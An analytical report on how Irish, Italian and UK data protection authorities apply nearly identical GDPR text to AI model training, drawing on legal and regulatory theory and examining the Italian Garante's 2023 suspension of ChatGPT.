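# Regulator discretion and statutory text: how data protection authorities have shaped what AI developers do

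## The shared law and the three authorities

Data protection law governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Companies that develop AI models come under both because they train on web pages, posts and chats written by real people. Each country has an independent authority that enforces the law, including the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante) in Italy and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in the UK. These three authorities apply almost the same articles, but companies have behaved differently under them. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 but left it running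 in Ireland and the UK. Meta paused its plan to train models on Facebook and Instagram posts in both the EU and the UK in June 2024, then went ahead in the UK months before it did so in the EU. These differences could come from less obvious variations in the legal wording or from regulators' decisions about when and how to enforce it.

### What the law asks of a company

Article 4 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (EUR-Lex, 2016) defines personal data very broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name in a forum thread counts, and so does a username if someone could work out who is behind it. A post remains personal data after its writer has made it public. "Processing" is defined just as broadly and includes collection, storage and use, so a company processes personal data when it scrapes a page and again when it trains a model on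 it. Under the law, that company is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data.

Under Article 6, all such processing is unlawful unless the company has one of six legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party. Contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task rarely fit the training of a commercial model. Consent would fit, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone whose words are on the web. That leaves legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f). AI providers often rely on this ground already (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), though lawyers have disputed whether they may.

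*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the Data Protection Commission's review of its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, divides the legitimate interests test into three parts. First, the company must have a legitimate interest, and building a useful chatbot can be one. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, which depends on whether the company could achieve the same thing with less data, or with data that exposes people less. Third, the company cannot rely on this legal ground if its interests are overridden by the interests or fundamental rights of the people affected, and the GDPR specifically mentions children here. Companies usually meet the first condition easily. The argument is mostly about the third, because the GDPR sets no threshold for it, such as a number of people or a type of post. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes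 the heads of the EU's national authorities, gave some guidance on applying the test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024.

Processing some kinds of data requires more than an Article 6 ground. Article 9 prohibits processing data on health, religion, political opinion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data. A scraped corpus is bound to contain such material, much of it posted by someone other than the person it describes.

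Several duties apply whichever legal ground a company relies on. Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell people how and why it uses their data, and on which legal ground. Article 14 covers people whose data the company did not collect from them directly, and it allows an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort, which matters a good deal to anyone who scrapes the web. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In this document, the company describes the processing, argues that it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and its measures against them. Article 5(2) requires the company to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator can ask for these documents and find fault with them without first proving that anyone was harmed.

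Whether a person has the right to object under Article 21 depends on the legal ground a company relies on to use their data. A company that relies on legitimate interests must stop using a person's data when that person objects for reasons relating to their particular situation, unless it can show compelling reasons that override the objection. Social-media companies have given their users opt-out forms because of this rule. A form that accepts every objection without asking for a reason gives people more than Article 21(1) does, so a regulator that recommends one can lead a company to do more than the text requires.

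### Powers and fines

Article 58 gives every authority the same powers. The first paragraph lets an authority investigate a company by ordering it to hand over information, auditing it, and getting access to its data and premises. The second paragraph lists ten corrective powers. At the mild end, an authority can warn a company that its planned processing is likely to break the law (Article 58(2)(a)), so a warning can come before a launch. It can also reprimand a company for a past infringement. Beyond that, it can order the company to bring its processing into line with the law in a specified way and by a specified date, order it to erase data, temporarily or permanently ban processing (Article 58(2)(f)), or fine it (Article 58(2)(i)).

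The corrective powers in Article 58 run roughly from light to heavy, but an authority does not have to start with the lightest. It can impose a ban first and fine later, or never fine at all. Article 83 lists eleven factors to weigh when deciding whether to fine and how much, including the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether it was intentional, previous infringements, and how well the company cooperated. It does not assign weights to them.

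The maximum fine depends on which article the company broke. For breaches of the basic principles, the legal ground or people's rights, Article 83(5) allows up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For failures over the DPIA, the limit is €10 million or 2%. A company that defies an authority's order also faces the 4% maximum, so even an order issued without a fine can lead to a large one. In the UK the top limit is £17.5 million or 4%. The different fixed sums don't matter for large companies, because 4% exceeds €20 million once turnover passes €500 million, and exceeds £17.5 million once it passes £437.5 million. In Dublin, Rome and London alike, the maximum for Meta or Google is 4% of worldwide turnover.

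### Which authority may act

The authorities' powers look equal on paper, but the rules on jurisdiction make them unequal in practice. Article 55 confines each authority to its own country. Under the one-stop-shop system in Article 56, a company that operates across the EU has a lead authority in the country of its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. The lead authority is the company's "sole interlocutor" for its cross-border processing. Other authorities can still handle purely local matters, but they must tell the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case.

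Under Article 60, the lead authority prepares a draft decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority accepts the objection, it circulates a revised draft for a further two weeks. If it does not, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which decides under Article 65 by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two in a complex case. If it misses that deadline, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision based on the EDPB's.

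This process starts when the lead authority submits a draft decision, which the GDPR requires it to do "without delay" but with no fixed deadline. The EU adopted a procedural regulation in late 2025 that sets deadlines, but they will only apply from 2027. While the lead authority is still investigating, or is talking to the company without having opened an investigation, the other authorities have no draft to object to. They can ask the lead authority for information under Article 61 and, if it fails to answer within a month, take a provisional measure in their own countries. They can also ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question of general application under Article 64(2).

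Their strongest option is the urgency procedure in Article 66. In exceptional circumstances, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people may bypass the lead authority and immediately adopt provisional measures, which apply only in its own territory and for at most three months. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. Article 66(3) lets any authority make a similar request when the competent authority has failed to take appropriate action.

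The one-stop-shop covers only companies with an establishment in the EU. A foreign company without one has no lead authority and answers to each national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante could act against it in 2023 without asking the Irish authority or any other. The text of the law therefore explains part of the Garante's apparent boldness in that case.

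The UK removed this whole layer when its version of Chapter VII lapsed on 31 December 2020. That chapter contained the one-stop-shop, the EDPB's dispute procedure and the Article 66 urgency procedure, and the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) no longer includes it. The ICO cannot take part in EU decisions or be outvoted by EU authorities. It can act against a company with headquarters in Dublin without an urgency procedure, because it does not have to defer to a lead authority.

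### The DPC, the Garante and the ICO

The DPC regulates every organisation in Ireland, but its influence in Europe comes from Article 56, which makes it the lead authority for companies with their European headquarters there. These include many of the largest technology companies, such as Meta, Google, X and LinkedIn. The DPC can open a formal inquiry, which can end in a finding of infringement and a fine. It also runs a voluntary process called supervision engagement, in which a company shows it a planned product and receives recommendations. The DPC calls this model a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets it influence design before any processing starts. The GDPR has no article on such talks, so they rest on an authority's general tasks of monitoring and of making companies aware of their obligations. Under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the DPC can also apply to the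 High Court for an order that suspends, restricts or prohibits processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It has to persuade a judge, but it can do so before it has finished an inquiry or sent a draft decision to its counterparts.

The Garante supervises public bodies and companies in Italy, and parliament elects its four members. It is seldom the lead authority for a large American company, so in most cross-border cases it can comment, object, or use Article 66. It can act alone where the matter is purely Italian or the company has no establishment in the EU. Article 58(6) of the GDPR allows member states to give their authorities additional powers. Italy has used it to add an unusual power in Article 166(7) of the Italian Privacy Code, which lets the Garante order an offender to run a public information campaign about data protection rights, on a plan the Garante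 approves beforehand. For a consumer brand this may hurt more than a modest fine, since the company has to pay for publicity about its own infringement.

The ICO enforces the UK GDPR against anyone who handles the data of people in the UK, including companies that run their European business from Dublin and deal with the DPC for their EU users. Article 58(2) of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* contains the same ten corrective powers as the EU text, word for word apart from the name of the body that holds them. Under domestic law, the ICO uses an enforcement notice to order or ban something and a penalty notice to impose a fine. *Preventing harm, promoting trust*, the ICO's strategy for AI and biometrics, sets out plans for a statutory code of practice. The ICO also says it will work with the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which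 other products run, to secure lawful use of people's information in training. It reserves its formal powers for organisations that use personal information "recklessly" or try to avoid their responsibilities, a policy the UK GDPR does not dictate.

| | Ireland (DPC) | Italy (Garante) | United Kingdom (ICO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ground for AI training | Article 6(1)(f), legitimate interests | Same | Same |
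| Information, objection, DPIA | Articles 13–14, 21, 35 | Same | Same in substance |
| Corrective powers | Ten, in Article 58(2) | Same | Same ten, through statutory notices |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Same | £17.5 million or 4% |
| Cross-border cases | Lead authority for many large technology firms | Usually one of the authorities concerned | Outside the one-stop-shop; acts alone for the UK |
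| Urgent action | High Court application; Article 66 | Article 66, for up to three months | Enforcement notice; no Article 66 |
| Notable national addition | Section 134 of the 2018 Act | Order to run an information campaign | Compelled interviews and technical reports, since 2026 |

The rules on conduct and penalties, in the upper rows of the table, barely differ. The main textual differences are in the lower rows, which cover who may act, how fast, and with whose agreement. Explanations of corporate behaviour that assume the law is the same are therefore accurate about duties but miss the differences in procedure.

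### How the text is changing

The two versions have begun to diverge. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law on 19 June 2025 and has come into force in stages. According to the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, new statutory objectives for the ICO took effect on 20 August 2025. Most of the changes to the UK GDPR followed on 5 February 2026. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), from that date the regulator can request technical reports, compel witnesses to attend interviews, and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under the separate rules on electronic marketing and cookies. The same statement gave 19 June 2026 as the start date for organisations' duty to have a complaints procedure.

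The Act also changes the legal grounds for processing, but it does not settle the question of AI training. It creates a ground of "recognised legitimate interests", which, according to A&O Shearman's *Key Data Protection Changes Under The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a company can use when processing is necessary for one of a set list of purposes. Parliament has in effect already done the balancing for these purposes, which include matters such as crime, emergencies and the safeguarding of vulnerable people. None of them covers training a chatbot. The Act also adds examples of ordinary legitimate interests, but according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, this has little practical effect on the existing test for employers. AI developers in the UK still have to pass the three-part test.

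British law has changed more on the use of AI than on its training. Article 22 of the UK GDPR used to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, with a few exceptions. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Osborne Clarke, companies may now make significant decisions this way if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention, though the stricter rules still apply to sensitive data.

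The Act abolishes the office of Information Commissioner and transfers its functions to an Information Commission. Markson (2026) reported in *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* that a board shares the responsibility one commissioner used to hold. Article 58 has used the new name since 30 September 2026. The ICO made the British decisions on ChatGPT and on Meta's training data before the change.

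In the EU the comparable change is still a proposal. The European Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, in November 2025. The part that postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR is not in force. Its main provision on AI is a new Article 88c. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that this article would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests.

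In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported a compromise text in which member states rejected the new article outright. They later changed their position, and the text that the Council, which represents their governments, agreed on 21 October 2026 includes the idea as Article 88 bis. It would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of Article 6(1)(f) when they develop or operate an AI system, and it states that safeguards and the right to object apply. Sensitive data could remain in training sets only as an incidental residue. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

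Commentators disagree about how much this would change. In Cornelißen's view, it would write into law what providers already do and leave the balancing test intact, because that test is part of Article 6(1)(f). The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the same clause as a general permission under which the interests of AI companies would normally prevail, and points out that the rights and duties mentioned as safeguards already apply. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, since a clause that refers back to Article 6(1)(f) also brings in its override for people's rights. noyb's worry is more persuasive as a forecast of practice, because an authority ruling against a developer would have to explain why the balance failed for an activity that the legislature had just named as a proper use of Article 6(1)(f).

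None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. The package would also affect what regulators and complainants can find out. Companies would have to report a data breach only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have wider grounds to refuse a person's request for their own data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a trade union institute's study that applied the access-request amendments to four past workplace cases, including one in which Uber drivers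 had used access requests to obtain evidence. The study concluded that similar claims would become harder to win.

### Five choices

Within this text an enforcer still has a great deal to decide. "Discretion" is a loose word for it, and it covers five choices that can come apart:

1. Whether to act. Article 57 obliges an authority to handle complaints, but to investigate them only "to the extent appropriate". Opening an inquiry on its own initiative is up to the authority.
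2. Whom to act against. Many companies train on scraped or user data, and the GDPR does not rank them. The one-stop-shop narrows the field, since the Garante cannot ordinarily pick Meta.
3. When to act. An authority can step in before a launch, while a company is still drafting its DPIA, or years after the model is on the market.
4. Which tool to use. The range runs from voluntary talks through warnings, orders and bans to fines, and Article 58(2)(i) leaves the combination to "the circumstances of each individual case".
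5. When to stop. An authority may lift a ban, accept a company's commitments or close a file, and the text gives it very little guidance on what should be enough.

An authority can be bold on one of these and cautious on another. For example, it may act early but only make recommendations, or wait three years and then impose a large fine. Courts have set some limits, mostly on whether an authority may decline to act and which tool it may use.

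Authorities can also disagree about what the law requires, which is separate from how they choose to enforce it. For example, two authorities may disagree about whether the same opt-out form tips the Article 6(1)(f) balancing test in the developer's favour. The EDPB or the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a disagreement between the Irish and Italian authorities. No one can any longer settle one between the Irish DPC and the UK's ICO, so the two could come to apply different rules even though the article's wording is still the same in both countries.

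## How legal text and enforcement could each change a company's choices

A company that plans to train a model on its users' posts has to guess what the law requires and what the regulator will do if it guesses wrong. Legal philosophers have mostly written about the first guess, and economists and regulation scholars about the second. Their theories lead to different predictions about how the same company would behave under the Irish, Italian and British authorities.

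### How an open-ended law gets its content

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of H. L. A. Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, explains why a rule's wording settles only some cases. In Hart's example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or an electric toy car, because these have only some features of the plain cases. Hart calls this "open texture". It arises because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have no settled aim for unforeseen cases. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has not yet decided how much peace to give up for children with toy cars. The first official to deal with a toy car has to decide that, and Hart describes the decision as a choice between open alternatives.

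The GDPR's drafters had some clear examples of legitimate interests in mind, such as preventing fraud, but they had not decided how to weigh a developer's interest in training a better chatbot against the interests of someone whose old forum post is in the training data.

Lawmakers often know in advance that they cannot write a detailed rule, and Hart describes two ways to cope. They can set a vague standard, such as a "fair rate", and leave an administrative body to turn it into detailed rules before anyone faces a penalty. Or they can tell people to take "reasonable care", as the law of negligence does, and let a court decide afterwards whether they took enough. Article 6(1)(f) works like reasonable care, because the company does its own balancing and may learn years later that it balanced wrongly. The ICO's planned code of practice would move British law some way towards the "fair rate"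 method.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A 55 mph limit is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to work out what it requires, and so does whoever judges the case. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule means for them.

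The GDPR contains both rules and standards. The four-week period for objections to a draft decision and the 4% ceiling on fines are rules, while the legitimate interests test is a standard. On Kaplow's account, statutory wording should explain behaviour best in matters such as which authority may act. It should explain less about what a company must do before it trains on forum posts, because two authorities can interpret the same standard differently. Supervision engagement complicates this because it lets one company learn in advance what its regulator would accept, while competitors without such talks have only the standard to go by.

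Not everyone accepts that rules have plain cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits the 1958 debate in which the legal theorist Lon Fuller argued, against Hart, that a rule's wording could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller imagined citizens wanting to mount a working military truck in a park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that a ban on vehicles should apply. If Fuller is right, enforcers always have some choice. This disagreement matters little for AI training, because both Hart and Fuller would treat the balancing test as a matter of judgement. How much choice enforcers have still depends partly on how the legislature wrote the law. The text can therefore explain why two authorities were free to differ without always explaining what each of them did.

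### What enforcers can do with their choices

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer, was more interested in what officials do with that freedom. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he says an official has discretion whenever the effective limits on the official's power leave a choice, including the choice to do nothing. That definition covers all five choices open to a data protection authority, from whether to act to when to stop, so a regulator uses its discretion when it leaves a company alone as much as when it bans a product.

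Davis worried most about selective enforcement because "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". The book's remedies are to confine discretion with rules, structure it with open procedures, and check it through supervision and review. Other authorities and the courts can do a good deal of checking in a formal GDPR inquiry. Voluntary talks allow much less, since outsiders may not see the recommendations and there is no decision to appeal.

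The sociologist Reiss (1970), who reviewed the book for the *Michigan Law Review*, objected that Davis gave no evidence that unstructured discretion causes injustice or that his remedies reduce it. Reiss also noted that every agency with a limited budget enforces selectively, and that rules can also leave room for arbitrary choices. The objection is fair, so Davis's argument is a reason to look for similar companies that were treated differently, but not to assume that they exist.

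Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain how an authority can change what companies do even if it seldom punishes any of them. They begin with an old quarrel between people who think companies obey only when they fear tough sanctions and people who think persuasion works. In their view a company has both a profit-seeking side and a law-abiding side. If a regulator only persuades, the profit-seeking side will take advantage. If it mostly punishes, it insults people who meant to comply, and its inspectors spend their time in court. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend "tit-for-tat", a strategy from game theory, which in regulation works like this:

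1. The regulator starts by explaining and persuading. Supervision engagement belongs here.
2. If the company stalls or cheats, the regulator responds with something heavier, such as a warning letter.
3. If the company still resists, the regulator moves on to a civil fine, then prosecution, then suspension of the company's licence, and finally its permanent loss. A data protection authority has no licence to take away, but a ban on processing can have much the same effect.
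4. When the company cooperates again, the regulator forgives it and returns to persuasion.

Most cases should end at the first step and very few at the last, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite draw the sequence as a pyramid. The middle steps make the threat credible. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air cannot realistically use it for a minor offence, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational company holds out even when compliance would be cheap, because negotiation at least postpones the cost and may reduce it. Escalation removes this incentive because each refusal brings a heavier response.

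They also argue that the more severe a regulator's top sanction is, the more cases it can settle with its mildest measures. They cite a study that sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the drug regulator could keep a costly new product off the market. But the data could not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals, so the study shows that mild enforcement and strong powers go together, but not whether the combination works. The idea still spread widely. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement, and Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, complains that scholars have largely reduced a broader theory to the pyramid.

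On paper, the Irish, Italian and British authorities can escalate to penalties of about the same severity. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, the authorities differ in how far companies believe each would go. This makes enforcement figures hard to interpret, because an authority may issue few fines either because companies take its threats seriously and give way in talks, or because it is so timid that they ignore it. To tell which, one has to look at what the authority did after a company refused.

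### A deterrence calculation

Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* gives a simple account of how enforcement affects a decision. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from any other use of their time and money. If an offence brings an income of Y, and the offender faces a probability p of a punishment equivalent to a fine of f, the expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the product p·f matters.

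In an invented example, a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so Regulator A and Regulator B can each fine it up to €400 million. Proper compliance would cost it €12 million in each country. A investigates slowly and sometimes imposes a large fine, while B stops products quickly and seldom fines anyone.

| Invented figures | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sanction | Fine of €200 million | Immediate stop costing €60 million |
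| Chance of the sanction | 5% | 30% |
| Expected cost of not complying | €10 million | €18 million |
| Cost of complying | €12 million | €12 million |
| What the company does | Carries on | Complies |

The company complies only under B, although both regulators apply the same law with the same maximum fine. Raising the legal maximum would not change its choice under A unless A then imposed larger fines.

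The wording of the law can still matter in this model because it affects how likely a fine is to survive in court. Suppose that A's 5% consists of a 10% chance that A brings a case and a 50% chance that the fine survives an appeal. If the legislature clarified the law so that 80% of such fines survived, the chance of paying would rise to 8% and the expected cost to €16 million, and the company would comply. It would also comply if the law stayed vague but the chance of A bringing a case rose to 15%, since the expected cost would then be €15 million. An outsider who saw only the company's change of plan could not tell whether the law or its enforcement had changed.

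Becker shows that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a punishment, and people who like risk respond more to its probability. A cautious board might therefore comply under A, paying €12 million to avoid a small chance of losing €200 million. Becker also notes that raising fines costs the state less than catching more offenders, so if offenders dislike risk or are indifferent to it, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Ayres and Braithwaite's point about credibility is a strong objection to that policy, because a company may doubt that any authority would impose such a fine.

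The example leaves out several things that affect real companies:

- **Delay.** B's stop takes effect at once, whereas A's fine may be years away. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a 5% chance of €200 million in four years' time is worth only about €6.8 million today.
- **Reputation.** Braithwaite and Brent Fisse interviewed executives at large corporations that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. The executives cared deeply about the bad publicity, though it had seldom done serious damage to profits. A public ban on a consumer product may therefore hurt more than its cost in lost sales.
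- **Repeated dealings.** The company will need the same regulator's goodwill for its next product, so it may give way on a point it could have won. Ayres and Braithwaite's strategy depends on this, and Becker's single decision leaves it out.
- **Uncertainty about the law.** A company that does not know whether its training is lawful may do more than the law requires, or may treat the open question as a reason to go ahead. The model does not predict which.

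The model also treats a company as if it were one person. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety managers in coal mines who privately told inspectors about a hazard and asked them to insist on repairs that head office had refused to pay for. A company's data protection officer could use a regulator in the same way. Even a mild recommendation could then have a large effect, because somebody inside the company already wanted the change.

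Some companies comply even where the model predicts they won't. Braithwaite's fieldwork included nursing homes in places where the authorities never prosecuted, and many for-profit homes there still agreed to expensive improvements, often "because it is the law". Where that attitude is common, differences between regulators should matter less than differences between companies.

### One strict rule for every market

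So far, each company has responded to each regulator separately, but a company might instead follow one set of rules in every country. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued that EU rules become global rules because companies adopt them everywhere, without a treaty or pressure on other governments. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions. The market must be large, the authorities must be able to enforce the rules, and the rules must be strict. The target of the rules, such as consumers, must be unable to move elsewhere. It must also be illegal, impractical or uneconomic for the company to behave differently in different places.

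The last condition matters most here. Bradford's example from data protection is Google, which found it technically difficult to separate its European data collection from the rest and so adjusted its worldwide operations to European standards. Carmakers build to different emission standards for different regions, so the effect fails there. Bradford adds that companies may later find ways to separate operations they cannot separate now.

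A social-media platform knows roughly where its account holders live and can leave some of them out of AI training, and a chatbot provider can block users by location. OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy alone and Meta's earlier restart in the UK show that both companies could treat countries differently. A developer that scrapes the web, however, often cannot tell where the writer of a post lives, and it usually wants to sell one model everywhere. The Brussels Effect should therefore be stronger for scraped text than for platform data.

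When a company uses one version of its product in both countries, this hides the difference between their regulators. In the invented example, a company that complies only under regulator B spends €12 million there and faces an expected loss of €10 million under regulator A, a total of €22 million. Complying in both countries costs €24 million. If running two versions of the product adds more than €2 million, the company complies in both, and an observer in A's country may credit A with a change that B caused.

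Company practice can also shape the wording of the law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company first complies with the strictest regime and then lobbies other jurisdictions to adopt similar rules, because its compliance spending has become a barrier to competitors. The EU's draft clause on AI training may also follow company practice, though in a more permissive direction, if Cornelißen is right that it writes down what providers already do.

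*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that Bradford's description has come to be treated as a claim that European rules deserve to govern, when companies that conform may only be managing risk. This criticism seems to apply more to how others use the idea than to *Exporting Standards*, where Bradford calls the purpose descriptive and writes that foreign companies would often prefer a different rule. But it suggests that a company may drop a practice once the strict regulator relaxes. A company may also avoid the strict rule altogether. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) discusses developers who could process copyrighted works outside the EU, rely on doubts about how far EU copyright law reaches, and still affect the EU market with the resulting models.

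### Capture and the choice of a home regulator

Bradford's point about targets that cannot move applies to users in the EU, so a company that wants European customers cannot escape the GDPR's duties. But the company can move its headquarters within the EU, which changes its lead authority. It could therefore choose its enforcer without giving up any customers.

That so many American companies are in Dublin does not prove that they went there to get a more lenient regulator. Ireland also offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce, and Google and Facebook both set up there in the 2000s, long before the one-stop-shop began in 2018. Better evidence would be a company that moved its main establishment after a regulator became stricter, or a lead authority that treated companies based in its country more leniently than others for similar conduct.

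Such gentleness could be a sign of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the cooperation they recommend makes capture more likely, because the same officials and managers deal with each other for years. They propose giving citizens' groups a role in enforcement, which groups such as noyb already partly fill in data protection by bringing complaints. From outside, a captured regulator and a persuasive one can look alike, since both hold many meetings and impose few fines, but a persuasive regulator should obtain product changes that cost the company something.

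### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same case. In the most useful comparisons, one factor varies and the others stay nearly the same, such as when one company faces two authorities over the same product in the same month.

| If this drives behaviour | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the duties | Companies act alike wherever Articles 6, 14 and 21 are alike, and change when the wording changes | One company treats users differently under identical articles |
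| Wording on procedure and jurisdiction | Conduct depends on whether a company has a lead authority and who may act against it | Authorities in the same legal position get very different results |
| Regulator discretion | Changes follow soon after an authority acts or makes a credible threat, and companies it leaves alone do not change | Companies change before any contact, or ignore the authority at no cost |
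| Market size, with conduct that is hard to split | A company follows the strictest authority's demands everywhere | It runs different versions in different countries |
| Type of product | Scraped-data chatbots and social-media platforms fare differently under the same authority | The same product fares differently under two authorities |
| Timing | Early launches meet more trouble than later ones, whichever authority is in charge | Authorities differ over launches in the same month |
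| Company attitude | A company is cooperative or defiant with every authority, and its rivals behave differently under the same one | It gives way to one authority and resists another on the same issue |
| Choice of home regulator, or capture | Companies move to milder authorities, which ask little of those based there | The lead authority obtains costly changes from companies based in its country |

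## ChatGPT and DeepSeek under the Italian authority

In March 2023 ChatGPT was four months old. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so it still answered to each national authority separately. Only the Garante used a corrective power to stop the service. OpenAI changed a good deal over the following month, but it had started on some of the changes earlier, and other authorities were also asking it questions by then.

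### From a bug to a ban

On 20 March 2023 a fault in an open-source library mixed up traffic between ChatGPT users, so some saw the titles of others' chats. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The fullest account of what followed is the final decision in the case, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) (Decision 755), according to which the fault may have affected 440 people in Italy.

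OpenAI fixed the fault the same day. On 23 March it reported the breach to the Irish DPC, within Article 33's 72-hour limit, and the next day it emailed the users who might be affected. It did not notify the Garante. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary that week, and it later said it had assumed the DPC would pass the report on.

The Garante learned of the breach from the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI, under Article 58(2)(f), to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The president's main concerns were separate from the breach: OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, it had no legal ground for training on that data, ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

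A chatbot cannot answer Italian users without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Defying the order would have exposed OpenAI to the higher tier of fines. The order gave the company 20 days to report on its steps to comply, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, but OpenAI responded sooner. It offered to meet on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the Garante's four members by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April, OpenAI promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban.

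### Nine conditions and what OpenAI did about them

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, listed in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April to restore the service. They covered a notice about training, ways to object and to correct false data, the legal ground, and a basic age gate. The other two were an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and a plan by 31 May for proper age verification, which had to take effect by 30 September.

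OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. The table compares the main changes users could see with the earlier position, as OpenAI and the Garante described it.

| Subject | Before the order | After the order | Who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about training | A privacy policy in English, about users only | A notice on how OpenAI trains its models, linked from the policy; the policy visible before sign-up | People in Europe, and some of it elsewhere |
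| Objection by people who do not use ChatGPT | No mechanism | A web form | People in Europe |
| Opt-out for users' own chats | On request from launch; a web form from February 2023 | A form that was easier to find | Not confined to Italy |
| Declared age | No check | A date of birth from new users, with a block under 13; a declaration from existing users | Italy |
| Verified age, from autumn 2023 | No check | A selfie, identity document or card check by an outside firm, Yoti | Italy only |

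The Garante had asked for most of these tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI offered the inexpensive ones more widely but limited age verification, which costs money and discourages sign-ups, to Italy, a split that Bradford's theory predicts. According to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023), the new objection form was for users across the EU. In a statement reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante said that some of the new information had also reached people outside Europe.

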